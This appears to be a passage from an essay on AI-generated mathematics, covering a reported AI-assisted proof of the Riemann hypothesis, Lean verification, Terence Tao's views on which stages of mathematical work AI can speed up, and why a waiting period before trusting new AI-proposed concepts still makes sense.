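There is little reason to delay using a theorem once the checks are complete, because anyone can use it as stated. Many papers assume the Riemann hypothesis or its generalised form, and mathematicians can now drop that assumption without understanding Claude's argument. A concept is harder to use this way, because applying it to a new problem takes some idea of what made it work on the old one. David Manderscheid, a mathematician at the University of Tennessee, writes in CNA that people can't apply mathematics if they don't know why it works, which is too strong for theorems but closer to the truth for concepts.

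Delay can also be harmful when a concept would prevent damage. For example, a better definition of "safe" might exclude programs that destroy data, which the old one allows. The company relies on the old definition until the review ends, so the calculation above should include the losses it allows in the meantime.

Trusting results early burdens the people who check them. Vaishnavi Sundararajan, a computer scientist at the Indian Institute of Technology, Delhi, objected to releasing large numbers of unverified proofs and leaving researchers to check them without pay. Of the 290 OpenAI theorems with Lean code, Buzzard found about 38 whose code doesn't even state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI never claimed it did, but a reader who saw that a paper "comes with Lean code" could easily assume so. A system that proposes hundreds of concepts a month would use up experts' time in the same way,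 so an overseer might ask experts to digest only the concepts that have already passed a with-and-without test.

### What AI can speed up

On 9 October, six weeks before the Riemann proof appeared, Terence Tao gave a lecture at Caltech called "Math 2.0". He argued that solving problems is only a means to broader ends, and that pursuing solutions blindly is now "actively harmful" to mathematics. He compared open problems to lighthouses, which help people explore but aren't the destination. Failed attempts and partial results can teach more than the final solution. If machines reach the solution too quickly, people may never explore other routes.

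According to Superinteressante, Tao gave a talk earlier in the year that divided mathematical work into five stages: producing a proof, verifying it, explaining it, having the community digest it, and building it into theory and teaching. He said AI and Lean speed up the first two but can't do the other three alone.

The events of November partly support him. Claude and Alpöge needed about six weeks to find the proof, and the Lean groups needed a day to certify it. AI also helped people find faults quickly. Torres (2026) recounts in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* that on 20 November Ravi Vakil posted a 940-page draft proof of the generalised hypothesis by Alessandro Masullo, who had written it without AI. The number theorist Brian Conrad had been reading it for months. About eight hours after posting it, Vakil added that several people had reported problems they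 found with the help of AI models.

But AI also sped up the explaining, more than you would expect from Tao's division. Within ten days, people working with AI systems had cut the code to less than a hundredth of its length and drafted thousands of pages of exposition. Bryce Kerr, a mathematician in Australia, asks the machine for the new ideas and overall picture of an AI-written paper, then tries to fill in the details himself instead of reading the paper directly. This is a sensible way to save time, and filling in the details protects him from an explanation that only sounds good.

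Tao's concern about unexplored routes is harder to test, since nobody can see the ideas people would have had. Forecasts of what a problem requires are also unreliable. In March Tao said that proving the Riemann hypothesis would almost certainly take a new type of mathematics or a new connection between areas, and in October he suggested that humans and AI together might make progress around 2050. The first claim may still prove right, since early accounts of the proof describe an unexpected connection. Tao's concern is still useful to an overseer, who can ask for the failed attempts as well as the final definition. If a system tried forty definitions and rejected thirty-nine, the reasons for rejecting them show which conditions matter, much as the solids that violated Euler's formula did. A machine can keep those records more completely than a person can.

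AI can shorten independent use less than any other stage. More computing power can produce more users, but not users who came to the concept for their own reasons. It also can't supply cases that don't exist yet, such as an attacker with abilities that nobody has considered. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers $1 million for a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, requires an eligible publication, general acceptance by mathematicians and a wait of at least two years. Its president, Martin Bridson, says the institute wrote these rules "in a pre-AI era", and by early December it hadn't decided whether to award Alpöge the prize. A fixed wait still makes sense before anyone relies on a concept permanently, because it gives people who had no part in proposing the concept time to try it and find out where it fails.
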